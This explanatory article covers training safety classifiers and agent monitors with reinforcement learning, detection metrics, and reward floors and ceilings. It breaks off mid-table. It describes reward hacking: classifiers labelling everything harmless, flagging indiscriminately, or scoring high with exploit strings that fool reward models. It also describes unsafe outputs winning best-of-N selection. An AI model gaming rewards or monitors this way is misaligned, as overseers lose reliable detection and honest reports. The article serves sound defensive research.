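# Bounded rewards for safety classifiers: how floors and ceilings are meant to prevent reward hacking

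## Safety classifiers trained by reward

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt, a response or a record of behaviour as harmful or harmless. Developers also call it a guard model, or a monitor when it reads the record of what an AI agent has done. The classifier usually works beside a larger model that talks to users. *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a common arrangement. The classifier receives a list of safety policies and a user's prompt, sometimes with the larger model's reply. It returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the policy that the text violates. The system refuses an unsafe prompt and replaces an unsafe reply with a new one. Some classifiers have a narrower job. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained to read a patient's profile and a prescription and label the prescription safe or unsafe for that patient.

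Many of these classifiers are language models that write a verdict as text, often after some reasoning. Developers can therefore train them by reinforcement learning, in which a program gives each output a number, called the reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. The reward can rise while detection stays the same or gets worse, which researchers call reward hacking. One response is to limit the reward with a ceiling and a floor, the highest and lowest values an output can receive.

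### Training on labels and training by reward

The older way to train a classifier is supervised fine-tuning. Annotators (or a stronger model) supply the correct output for each item, and training raises the probability of that output, token by token. The loss is the negative log-likelihood:

loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the item and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the correct output. A verdict takes up only a few tokens beside a long explanation, so *AdaGuard* (2026), a guard model that works from policies its users write, gives the verdict tokens extra weight in this sum. The loss is also known as cross-entropy, and *AP-Perf* (2019), a paper on training directly for detection metrics, describes it as a common proxy for accuracy. Supervised training has a stand-in objective too, then, though one that compares the model with a fixed answer.

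*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the reinforcement-learning method most of these classifiers use, describes both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with one formula. For each output, the formula takes the change to the model that would make that output more likely and multiplies it by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, the outputs come from the dataset and the coefficient is always 1. In reinforcement learning, the outputs come from the model being trained and the coefficient depends on the reward. A negative coefficient makes the output less likely.

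Reinforcement learning uses the label only to compute the reward, so the classifier has no correct text to copy and annotators need not write explanations. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), for instance, adds 0.5 to the reward when the model's safety status matches the label, however the model reached it. The drawback is that the model's reasoning goes unchecked. *RePolicy* (2026), a classifier for agent behaviour, rewards a valid format, choosing the right policy and reaching the right final judgement, and acknowledges that none of these rewards verifies the reasoning in between.

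Developers accept that drawback partly because imitation has faults too. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), heavy supervised fine-tuning made a guard model flag more harmless inputs. Training usually consists of a supervised stage followed by a reinforcement stage. Li and colleagues limited the supervised stage to 1,383 examples, enough to teach the output format.

### One GRPO step

*DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several outputs for the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

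Take a prompt that contains a set of safety policies and one item, a request for a text message that imitates a bank in order to obtain a password. The annotators' label is "unsafe", category "fraud". The classifier samples eight rollouts, each with a passage of reasoning, a verdict and a category. Li and colleagues score a rollout by the rule

R = format × (α₁ × verdict + α₂ × category)

The verdict and category terms are each 1 if the classifier's answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. The format term is 1 for a well-formed output, 0.5 for one with rambling text after its reasoning, and 0 for a malformed one. The weights α₁ and α₂ sum to 1, so R lies between 0 and 1.

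Suppose that both weights are 0.5 and all eight rollouts are well formed. Five have the right verdict and category and earn 1. One has the right verdict under the wrong category and earns 0.5. Two call the message safe and earn 0. The group's mean reward, μ, is 0.6875. The advantage of a rollout is its reward minus that mean:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − μ

The five fully correct rollouts each have an advantage of +0.31, and the two wrong ones each have −0.69. Training will also make the rollout with the right verdict but the wrong category less likely, since its advantage is −0.19 because most of the group scored higher.

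Most versions then divide by the group's standard deviation, σ:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here σ is 0.43, and the advantages become +0.73, −0.44 and −1.60. Li and colleagues omit the division by σ, as does Dr. GRPO, a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which argues that dividing gives extra weight to prompts whose rollouts nearly all agree. Khosravi and colleagues subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

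In the last part of the step, every token in a rollout is assigned that rollout's advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability by much in one update. Some versions add a penalty for drifting from the model produced by the supervised stage. The procedure then repeats with new prompts.

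Only differences inside a group count. Adding 10 to every reward changes nothing, because the mean rises by 10 as well, and a group in which all rewards are equal gives no update at all. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how often that happens when rewards are 0 or 1. If the model answers a given item correctly with probability p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous with probability

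pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

When training compares rollouts within a group, a group whose rollouts all get the same reward provides no learning signal. If the classifier gets an item right 95% of the time, this happens in about 66% of groups of eight rollouts. Across 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44%. A classifier that has mastered the easy items therefore learns mostly from the ones it is still unsure about.

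### The detection metrics

Developers judge the finished classifier by counting its verdicts on a set of labelled items. Suppose that a test set holds 1,000 items, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags: 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful: 80 out of 125, or 64%. Precision is much lower than the 5% figure might suggest because harmless items outnumber harmful ones nine to one. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

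F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which gives 0.71 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two parts, so a classifier cannot make up for very poor recall with perfect precision. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 93.5%.

Recall or the false positive rate can be misleading on its own. Khosravi and colleagues gave twelve models a GRPO stage after supervised fine-tuning and tested them on drugs absent from the training data. Recall rose in ten of the twelve, but the false positive rate also rose in seven. The worst case was ShieldGemma-2B, a small guard model, whose recall rose from 95.3% to 98.4% while its false positive rate rose from 15.4% to 40.1%. On Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, the same training nearly halved the false positive rate, from 24.6% to 12.9%, and lowered recall by three points. The reward was the same in both cases,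 so the starting model evidently matters a good deal.

### Reward hacking

A jump in false alarms is not yet proof of reward hacking, since the reward may have fallen as well. The formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a proxy reward, which training maximises, with a true reward, which measures what the designer wants. A policy in their sense is the learner's whole rule for producing outputs (nothing to do with a safety policy), and J(π) is the average reward that policy π collects. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with

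J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ the true reward, a move from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Suppose the proxy reward is 1 when the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, but the designer considers a missed harmful item ten times as bad as a false alarm. Count each false alarm as 1 penalty point and each miss as 10. The broad classifier, shown in the table, misses 20 harmful items and raises 45 false alarms. Its average proxy reward is 0.935, and its errors add up to 20 × 10 + 45 = 245 points. The narrow classifier flags only the 40 most blatant harmful items and raises no false alarms. It is right on 940 of 1,000 items, so its average proxy reward is slightly higher, at 0.94. But its 60 misses add up to 600 points, which makes it more than twice as bad by the designer's standard.

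Ordinary training conditions are enough to produce the narrow classifier. If the reward is for matching the label, answering "harmless" earns more on average whenever the chance of harm is below one half. But if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the designer would want a flag whenever that chance exceeds one in eleven. Training therefore pushes the classifier towards the wrong verdict on every item whose chance of harm is between one in eleven and one half. The proxy reward in this example has a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, but neither prevents this error.

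Skalse and colleagues show that, over the set of all stochastic policies (policies that choose their outputs with some randomness, as language models do), two rewards are unhackable by their definition only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Almost any workable reward for a classifier is therefore hackable in theory. The definition covers only whether a bad change in policy is possible, and a designer also needs to know whether training is likely to produce one. People also use "reward hacking" more loosely, to include cases where the reward rises while detection stays the same.

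### Bounds on the reward and constraints on the metric

A reward floor is the smallest reward an output can receive, and a reward ceiling is the largest. Some rewards, like the 0-or-1 match above, have both by construction, while others need them added. For example, if a reward gives a tenth of a point for each policy clause the explanation cites, a classifier could raise it indefinitely by citing more clauses. A ceiling of half a point would stop the reward from increasing after the fifth citation.

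A metric constraint is a required minimum or maximum on a detection metric, such as a false positive rate of at most 1%. It differs from a reward bound, though people confuse the two because both are numerical limits. The designer can guarantee a reward bound with a line of code that clips each output's reward to the allowed range, but a classifier may fail a metric constraint, which depends on its performance over many items. On the 900 harmless items in the table, a 1% limit allows nine false alarms. The broad classifier raises 45 and fails, even though every reward it received was between 0 and 1. The narrow classifier raises none and passes, but it misses 60% of the harm.

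A designer can enforce a constraint outside the reward. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers at Meta and met their precision and recall targets by using a separate validation set to choose the probability above which a verdict counts as a violation. A designer can also write the constraint into the reward, for example by giving zero to every output in a batch when the batch's false positive rate exceeds 1%. The 1% limit is still a metric constraint, and the zero is a reward floor if no output can receive less.

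### Rewards for items and metrics for datasets

The last example is unusual because it gives a whole batch one reward. In the GRPO step above, each reward belongs to one output about one item, and training maximises the average of these rewards. Some metrics, such as accuracy, are also averages of this kind. *Optimal Decision-Theoretic Classification Using Non-Decomposable Performance Metrics* (2015) explains that accuracy splits into a sum of scores for single examples, whereas F1 and related metrics do not. *Consistent Classification Algorithms for Multi-class Non-Decomposable Performance Metrics* (2015) gives the general condition. A metric equals an average score per example if it is a linear function of the shares of items in the cells of a table like the one above.

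F1 fails that condition because the number of flagged items, which depends on all the classifier's other verdicts, sits in a denominator. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Catching one more harmful item raises the broad classifier's F1 by 0.006 and the narrow classifier's by 0.010. Because the same correct verdict on the same item can change F1 by different amounts, no fixed reward per item can reproduce F1. Average reward and F1 can even rank the classifiers differently. Here the narrow classifier has the higher average reward but the lower F1, at 0.57 against 0.71 for the broad one.

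GRPO also makes precision and F1 hard to use as rewards, because all the rollouts in a group answer the same prompt. A group about a harmless item contains no hits and a group about a harmful item contains no false alarms, so neither metric is useful within a single group. A designer who wants to reward F1 has to compute it over a batch of different items and then decide how to divide it among the outputs, or else settle for a per-item reward that weights misses and false alarms differently.

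## Choosing the detection metric and finding its shortcuts

A designer can test a metric before training by calculating the score a classifier would get if it ignored the content. The simplest such classifiers always answer "harmless" or always answer "harmful". If one of them scores nearly as well as a useful classifier, training may produce that one instead.

On a set of 1,000 items, 50 of them harmful, a useful classifier with 80% recall and a 4% false positive rate catches 40 harmful items and raises 38 false alarms. The table compares it with a classifier that always answers "harmful" and one that always answers "harmless", on this set and on a balanced set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless items.

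| | Always "harmless" | Always "harmful" | Useful classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, either set | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy, 5% harmful | 95% | 5% | 95.2% |
| Precision, 5% harmful | undefined | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| F1, 5% harmful | 0 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy, balanced | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| Precision, balanced | undefined | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| F1, balanced | 0 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

### Accuracy

Many guard models learn from a reward that amounts to accuracy. *RSafe* (2025) gives full reward for a correct verdict and none for a wrong one. *ProGuard* (2025), which covers images as well as text, gives one point for a correct verdict on the prompt and one for a correct verdict on the reply. If either is harmful, it gives up to one more point for the category.

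The shortcut is to call everything harmless. On the 5% set, a switch from the useful classifier to that constant verdict loses 40 correct answers and gains 38, so all the useful classifier's work is worth 0.2 percentage points. In general, a classifier beats "always harmless" on accuracy only if

share harmful × recall > share harmless × false positive rate

When 5% of items are harmful, a classifier is more accurate than one that labels everything safe only if its recall is more than 19 times its false positive rate. At a 4% false positive rate, that means recall above 76%. If only 1% of items were harmful, no classifier with a 4% false positive rate could be more accurate than one that labels everything safe.

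Something similar happens in practice. *Large Language Models are Good Relational Learners* (2025) trained language models to make predictions from databases, including on one task where 5% of the examples were positive. The models usually reached very high accuracy but ranked positives above negatives poorly. To address this, the paper used a focal loss, a version of the supervised loss that can weight the classes differently and gives less weight to examples the model already predicts well.

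The mix of safe and unsafe examples also determines whether accuracy reveals that a model gives the same verdict every time. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3Guard, a guard model built for prompts and replies, on a benchmark of actions by AI agents. Its F1 was 0, so it caught none of the unsafe actions, but its accuracy works out at about 71%. Khosravi and colleagues found similar behaviour in an untrained Llama-Guard-7B, which flagged 0.3% of unsafe prescriptions and no safe ones. Its accuracy was only 48% because just over half of the prescriptions were unsafe.

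GRPO makes it hard for a model to stop giving the same verdict on every item. Once all eight rollouts label every item "harmless", the rewards within each group are equal, so no group produces an update. *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows the same stall in a model that answers questions about driving scenes, with equal rewards within every group by the end of 500 training steps. The paper suggests a larger reward for correct answers on safety-critical questions, but this cannot produce an update from a unanimous group, because the group's rewards would still be equal.

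### Class weights and balanced batches

The usual fix for accuracy is to give the two classes equal total weight. Zheng and colleagues weight each item by the size of the batch divided by twice the number of items in its class, within set limits. Without those limits, a harmful item in the 5% set would weigh 10 and a harmless one 0.53. A classifier that gives every item the same verdict would then score 0.5, and the useful classifier would score 0.88. A classifier that flags at random would also score 0.5 on average, however often it flags.

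Equal class weights can still reward excessive flagging. A classifier with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate would earn 0.90 and beat the useful one, even though it raises 95 false alarms for 45 hits. With these weights, one miss counts as much as 19 false alarms, which may not be what the designer wants.

In GRPO, applying a class weight to the rewards has no effect. All the rollouts in a group concern the same item, so the weight multiplies all their rewards by the same number. The group's standard deviation grows by the same factor, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. Zheng and colleagues therefore apply the weight to the advantages after this division.

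They tested the method on StepGuard, a model with 4 billion parameters that checks an AI agent's tool calls before the agent carries them out. Each output earned 0.5 for the right verdict and another 0.5 if it also named the right risk category. Supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 demonstrations had left the model too ready to flag, with a false positive rate of about 31%. Zheng and colleagues compared four ways to continue from there:

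- standard GRPO
- "safe upsampling", with 70% safe items in the training data
- fixed weights of 1.5 for safe items and 0.5 for unsafe ones
- Balance-GRPO, their own method, which recalculates the weights for each batch

Balance-GRPO combines the class-size weight with a second weight based on the gap between the model's accuracy on safe and unsafe items. It compares this gap with a target and increases the second weight of whichever class is behind, while the other class's second weight stays at 1. It ignores small deviations from the target and caps large ones.

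| Training | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 91.1% | 30.7% | 79.7% | 81.0% |
| Standard GRPO | 88.3% | 24.7% | 81.5% | 81.9% |
| Safe upsampling | 76.2% | 15.5% | 81.4% | 80.1% |
| Fixed weights | 77.5% | 14.6% | 81.8% | 80.4% |
| Balance-GRPO | 86.4% | 21.6% | 82.2% | 82.1% |

The four methods differ by at most 0.8 points in accuracy but by up to 12 points in recall. Compared with standard GRPO, fixed weights lowered the false alarm rate by about ten points and recall by almost eleven. Balance-GRPO changed both by less.

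Zheng and colleagues also used the classifier to guard an agent in two simulated environments. Replacing standard GRPO with Balance-GRPO raised the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks from 85.3% to 90.7% in AgentDojo and from 60.0% to 66.7% in AgentDyn. It also raised the share of attacks that succeeded by 0.3 percentage points in each. That looks like a good trade, though it would not suit every deployment. If the rates in the table held on the 5% set, Balance-GRPO would give about 43 hits and 205 false alarms, compared with about 39 hits and 139 false alarms for fixed weights, so a team with few human reviewers might well prefer fixed weights.

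### Recall and F1

Rewarding recall alone creates the opposite shortcut, since a classifier that always answers "harmful" earns the maximum. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) reports an equivalent shortcut in a model trained to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools. When the reward counted only recall, the share of required calls that the model made, it learned to make 18.33 calls per question where 3.15 were needed on average. Recall reached 98%, precision fell to 20%, and in 97% of cases the model used up its allowance of calls without giving an answer. Three other versions of the reward also included precision, and with each of them the model made just over three calls per question.

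F1 is the standard way to add precision. *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for a model that checks screenshots against a list of design principles. Each output contains roughly 10 to 18 scored labels, one to three of them violations, so the program can calculate F1 for a single output. If two of 14 principles are violated, labeling them all "clean" gives 86% accuracy but an F1 of 0, while flagging all 14 gives an F1 of 0.25.

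How well F1 resists a constant verdict depends on the class mix. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) writes it as

F1 = 2πr / (π(1 + r) + (1 − π)q)

where π is the share of harmful items, r is recall and q is the false positive rate. Setting r and q to 1 gives the score for "always harmful", which is 2π / (1 + π). This is 0.10 when 5% of items are harmful and 0.67 on a balanced set. Balanced batches, which cure accuracy of its shortcut, therefore make the F1 shortcut much more profitable. A cautious classifier with 50% recall and a 1% false positive rate has an F1 of 0.66 on the balanced set, slightly less than it would get for flagging everything. On the 5% set the same classifier has 0.59 against 0.10.

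The designer can keep the balanced batches and correct the formula. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes a "calibrated F1", which takes recall and the false positive rate from the data but replaces the observed class mix with a chosen one. With the chosen mix set to 5% harmful, the useful classifier scores 0.63 regardless of the batch's actual mix.

A reward that includes F1 can still be exploited when F1 is only one part of it. Khosravi and colleagues trained a classifier that gives a verdict on a prescription and can raise any of 17 flags for categories of risk. For a prescription with one decisive risk, their reward gave 0.5 for the right verdict, 1.5 for the decisive flag, up to 0.5 for F1 over the other flags and 0.2 for a complete set of flags. An answer with the right verdict and all 17 flags raised would lose only the F1 part and score 2.2 out of 2.7, leaving aside a small bonus for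 weak categories. In an early run, Khosravi and colleagues saw the model flag categories indiscriminately. They then subtracted 0.3 for every false flag, which lowers that answer's reward to −2.6.

### Recall at a fixed precision or false positive rate

Developers often fix one error rate, to limit reviewers' workload or the number of users wrongly blocked, and measure how much harm the classifier catches at that rate. Typical metrics are recall at 90% precision and recall at a 2% false positive rate. Both need a score for each item so that the developer can adjust the flagging threshold. A classifier that gives every item the same score does badly on both, because no threshold can separate the items.

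A classifier that reasons before giving its verdict may not produce usable scores. Liu and colleagues found that once the reasoning had reached a conclusion, the probability of the verdict was usually close to 0 or 1. This hurt recall at 90% precision because a threshold had few intermediate scores to separate. One of their remedies was to sample several passages of reasoning and average the resulting probabilities.

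The shortcut for a precision target is to measure precision on an easier mix of items. A classifier with 80% recall reaches 90% precision on the balanced set if its false positive rate is at most 8.9%. On the set with 5% positives, that rate has to stay below 0.47%, because 1,000 items yield 40 hits and a fifth false alarm would bring precision under 90%. Measuring precision on the mix expected in use, or reweighting the counts to match it, removes the shortcut.

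The effect of a limit on the false positive rate depends on which harmless items the set contains, though not on the class mix. Suppose 900 of the 950 harmless items are small talk and 50 are near misses, such as a nurse asking about a dangerous dose. A 2% limit allows 19 false alarms, so the classifier could flag 19 of the 50 near misses (38%) and still pass.

The fix is to include more difficult harmless items, or to report a second false positive rate only for harmless items that look unsafe. Khosravi and colleagues chose safe cases so that about half looked risky, which kept a model from treating every abnormality as a hazard. Zheng and colleagues added harmless examples that use the same tools as the unsafe ones, and F1 on one of their benchmarks rose from 69.2% to 75.2% at the supervised stage.

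### Rewards built on metric constraints

A reward can include the limit on false positives, for example by counting recall only when the false positive rate is under 2%. A classifier that always answers "harmless" then earns nothing because its recall is zero, and so does one that always answers "harmful", since it breaks the limit. A strict classifier with 60% recall and 18 false alarms stays under the limit and earns 0.60.

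The useful classifier, with its 38 false alarms, also gets no reward, which is the weakness of this design. Lowering its false positive rate from 4% to 3% leaves the reward unchanged, so training does not reinforce the improvement. Once the classifier is under the limit, the reward gives no incentive to reduce false alarms further, and training may raise the false positive rate up to the limit for a little more recall.

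A smoother alternative charges for false alarms at a price that changes during training:

reward = recall − λ × (false positive rate − 0.02)

The multiplier λ sets the size of the penalty for exceeding the limit. The training program raises λ while the classifier is over the limit and lowers λ while it is under. At λ = 10, the useful classifier gets a reward of 0.60 and the strict one gets 0.61, so the penalty is just large enough to favour the strict one. At λ = 5, the useful classifier would still get the higher reward, 0.70 against 0.61.

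*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes three rewards for agents with spending limits. Gate gives no credit for an attempt that goes over budget. Rate uses a multiplier that the program adjusts according to how often the agent overspends. Dual adds a penalty for the size of the overspend.

Simple algebra can also turn a precision target into a reward. *LLM-Enhanced Self-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Step E-Commerce Payment Fraud Risk Detection* (2025) starts from the requirement that precision exceed some level α when a system blocks payments. Multiplying out the fraction gives

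(1 − α) × hits − α × false alarms > 0

The paper uses the left-hand side as the reward, counting money rather than items. With α at 0.9, each hit adds 0.1 and each false alarm subtracts 0.9. The useful classifier totals −30.2 on the 5% set, while the "always harmless" shortcut again scores higher, with 0.

This reward is also stricter than the target it came from. Precision is an average over all flags, so a classifier can make a few doubtful flags and still meet the target if the rest are certain. Suppose it flags 30 items that are certainly harmful and ten that each have a 70% chance of being harmful. Its expected precision of 92.5% meets the target. But each doubtful flag has an expected reward of −0.2, so training would remove all ten and lose about seven hits. The designer can restore the incentive to flag such items by adding a separate reward for recall and using the precision expression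 only as the constraint.

### From a batch score to credit for each item

GRPO cannot directly use a batch's F1 as the reward for every output in the batch, because all the rollouts for an item would then receive the same reward and their advantages would be zero. The designer therefore has to work out how much each verdict contributed to the F1.

This is easy with the multiplier reward above, because recall and the false positive rate are both averages within a class. On the 5% set at λ = 10, each hit adds 1/50, or 0.02, to the reward, and each false alarm subtracts 10/950, or about 0.01.

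F1 needs an approximation, which the designer can get by calculating how much F1 would change with one more hit or one more false alarm. For a classifier whose current F1 is F, a false alarm lowers F1 by F / (2 − F) times as much as a hit raises it. For the useful classifier that ratio is 0.45, so flagging an item raises expected F1 when its chance of being harmful is above 0.31. The ratio rises as F1 improves, so the program has to update the credits during training.

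These calculations need roughly accurate counts, which small batches do not provide. Khosravi and colleagues use eight prompts per step. If only 5% of items are harmful, 66% of such batches would contain no harmful items, and recall would be undefined.

The score given to cases without flags can determine what the classifier learns. Khosravi and colleagues set F1 to 1 when neither the label nor the answer contains a flag, which is sensible for one patient with no risks. If a designer applied the same rule to batches of eight items, a classifier that always answers "harmless" would earn an average F1 of 0.66, against about 0.73 for the useful classifier. When F1 is computed once over all 1,000 items, the first scores 0 and the second 0.63. Scoring in batches of eight therefore shrinks the gap between them from 0.63 to about 0.07.

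Constraints suffer too. In a batch with 61 harmless items, a 2% limit allows one false alarm. A classifier whose true rate is 4% would pass in about 29% of such batches, and one whose true rate is 1.5% would fail in about 23%. Running totals over many batches reduce this noise, although the older counts come from an earlier version of the classifier. (A finished classifier's measured false positive rate has statistical error as well.)

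### Rare categories of harm

A metric that treats all harmful items alike can hide a complete failure on some of them. Suppose that the 50 harmful items consist of 30 about fraud, 15 about harassment and five about building weapons. Two classifiers, here called the even and the uneven one, both catch 40 of them:

| | Fraud (30) | Harassment (15) | Weapons (5) | Pooled recall | Average of category recalls |
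|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even classifier | 24 | 12 | 4 | 80% | 80% |
| Uneven classifier | 27 | 13 | 0 | 80% | 59% |

Two classifiers that catch the same number of harmful items in a test set have the same pooled recall, even if they miss different kinds of harm. Their precision and F1 also match if they raise equally many false alarms. A classifier could reach 90% recall and still miss every weapons item. Class weights do not help, because they balance harmful items against harmless ones, not different kinds of harm against each other.

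Khosravi and colleagues' results show a milder form of this. On Qwen3-8B, recall for unsafe prescriptions was 97.4% both before and after GRPO, but F1 fell from 16.7% to 0 for tobacco risks and from 54.5% to 42.1% for weight risks. Weight F1 fell in eleven of the twelve models they trained. The test set had only eight tobacco cases and twelve weight cases, so any single figure is unreliable, but eleven declines out of twelve are unlikely to be chance alone.

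Khosravi and colleagues attribute the decline to the penalty for false flags, which they had added to stop indiscriminate flagging. A model that is unsure about an unfamiliar category can avoid the penalty by never flagging it. The reward also included a bonus for each model's three weakest categories, but only categories with at least 25 validation cases qualified. Ten of the 17 categories, including tobacco and weight, had fewer, so the bonus could not apply to the categories that most needed it.

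Class imbalance can also affect the choice of architecture. *Towards Trustworthy Multimodal Moderation via Policy-Aligned Reasoning and Hierarchical Labeling* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a moderation system in which about 20% of the posts at the decision stage were risky. A small model filters out safe posts, and a larger one, trained with GRPO, assigns categories to the rest. The larger model can then be devoted to distinguishing kinds of harm, but it never receives posts with rare harms that the filter misclassifies as safe.

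A designer can make the reward sensitive to rare harms by using the average of the category recalls, or by requiring a minimum recall in each category. The average would favour the even classifier by 21 points. But it also makes each weapons item worth six times as much as a fraud item, so one wrong label among the five weapons items moves the reward by almost seven points. Unlike weighting alone, collecting more examples of the rare category reduces that risk.

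## Setting a ceiling on the reward

A reward of 0 or 1 for matching the label already has a ceiling, but models can still game it. Liu and colleagues found models gaming this kind of reward in content moderation, and *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same in mathematics and programming. A designer has to add a ceiling when part of the reward comes from a reward model, a second model that learns from human preferences to score text, such as a classifier's explanations. A reward model's scores often have no maximum, and it may give a few strange outputs far higher scores than they deserve.

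Suppose a reward model gives careful explanations a reward of 0.6. It gives a meaningless string of policy terms 10 on one item in ten and 0 on the other nine, and the classifier cannot distinguish the two kinds of item. Writing the string every time yields an average reward of 1.0, so training favours it over careful explanations. A ceiling of 1 reduces the string's average to 0.1, and training then favours the careful explanations.

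The result depends on how often the exploit works. If it works on a share p of the items and earns nothing on the rest, a ceiling of c makes it unprofitable when

p × c < reward for honest work

Here that means p below 0.6. If the string fooled the reward model on every item, it would get a reward of 1 each time and still earn more than the careful explanations.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed reward capping among ten preliminary ideas for preventing reward hacking. They noted that a learned reward function may have extremely high values in some direction that its designer never checked. They wrote that a cap can prevent "extreme low-probability, high-payoff strategies", which include the case above. The paper was a research agenda, and they did not test the idea.

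A cap on reward cannot stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes if the robot is rewarded for seeing no dirt, because closing its eyes earns the ordinary maximum, which doesn't exceed the cap. Similarly, a cap of 1 cannot stop a classifier from labeling everything harmless, since none of its outputs earns more than 1.

The second limitation is that a designer may need to cap the total reward instead of the reward at each step. For example, if a classifier receives a reward for each policy clause it cites, it could still increase its total under a per-citation cap by citing more clauses, so the cap has to apply to the sum.

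### How a rare error takes over

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how a search for high rewards can turn an error that affects one output in a hundred into the usual result. In constrained best-of-N sampling, a model writes N candidate answers, a safety filter removes those it classifies as unsafe, and a program returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. Like training, this process favours high-reward outputs, and more strongly as N grows, but it does not change the model.

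Their toy problem has three classes of candidate:

| Class | Share of candidates | Passes the filter | True reward | Standard deviation of reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 39% | Yes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe, accepted | 1% | Yes | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Unsafe, rejected | 60% | No | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The program has access only to a learned reward, which is the true reward plus a random error from a normal distribution. The accepted unsafe class is rare and has the lowest true reward, but its errors are five times as large.

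When at least one candidate passed the filter, the returned answer was unsafe 2.3% of the time with one candidate and 99.96% of the time with 8,192. The average true reward was 0.786 with one candidate and 0.200 with 8,192. Picking at random among the accepted candidates kept the unsafe share near 2.3% regardless of the number of candidates.

The size of the errors explains the change. A pool of 8,192 candidates contains about 3,200 safe ones and 82 accepted unsafe ones. The highest learned reward is typically about 1.5 among the safe ones and about 2.6 among the unsafe ones. When Wachi and colleagues gave both classes the same error size, the unsafe share fell to zero by N = 32. At an intermediate error size of 0.6, the unsafe share reached 69.7% with 8,192 candidates.

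Wachi and colleagues did not test a ceiling by itself, so its effect here is inferred from their set-up. A ceiling would help in this problem only if it were low enough for safe candidates to reach. With a ceiling of 1, about 16% of safe candidates and 21% of accepted unsafe ones would reach the maximum. Because safe candidates are 39 times as common, a random choice among those tied at the top would be unsafe only about 3.3% of the time. A ceiling of 2 would have almost no effect, because safe candidates almost never score that high and unsafe ones would still score highest.

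Wachi and colleagues tested two changes together. They clipped rewards to between 0 and 4, and they replaced the choice of the single best candidate with a random draw that moderately favours high rewards. At their main setting, this kept the unsafe share between 1.5% and 2.4%. The best unsafe candidate usually scored about 2.6, so the limit of 4 would rarely have applied, and the result is probably due mostly to the random draw.

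The effect was much weaker with real language models. Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each of 714 adversarial prompts, filtered them with Llama Guard and ranked them with the reward model Beaver. As N rose from 1 to 256, the share of returned answers that a second classifier judged unsafe rose from 9.1% to 13.4%. With another reward model, Skywork, the share fell to 6.8%. Both tests used the same responses and filter, so the difference came from how the reward models ranked the responses.

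### Four ways to bound a reward

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to bound a reward when training chat models. In the formulas below, r is the reward model's score and r′ is the reward used in training.

A fixed maximum replaces any higher score with a constant c:

r′ = min(r, c)

Running clipping keeps the score within one standard deviation of the average score so far:

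r′ = max(m − s, min(r, m + s))

where m and s are the running mean and standard deviation. Both limits move as training proceeds.

Min-max rescaling places the score between the lowest and highest values seen so far:

r′ = (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

The fourth form is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It takes the score after subtracting r_ref, the score of a reference response to the same prompt from the model that training started with:

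r′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r_ref)))

Fu and colleagues call this Preference as Reward, or PAR, because the result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new response to the reference. A response that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5. The curve is steepest at that point and flattens on either side. Raising a score from 5 to 10 points above the reference adds less than 0.01 to the reward.

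The next table applies each form to four explanations of the same verdict. Three are honest attempts, with raw scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the fourth is an exploit that scores 10. The calculations use a fixed maximum of 1, a running mean of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a running range of 0 to 10, and a reference score of 0.4.

| Form | Weak | Fair | Good | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
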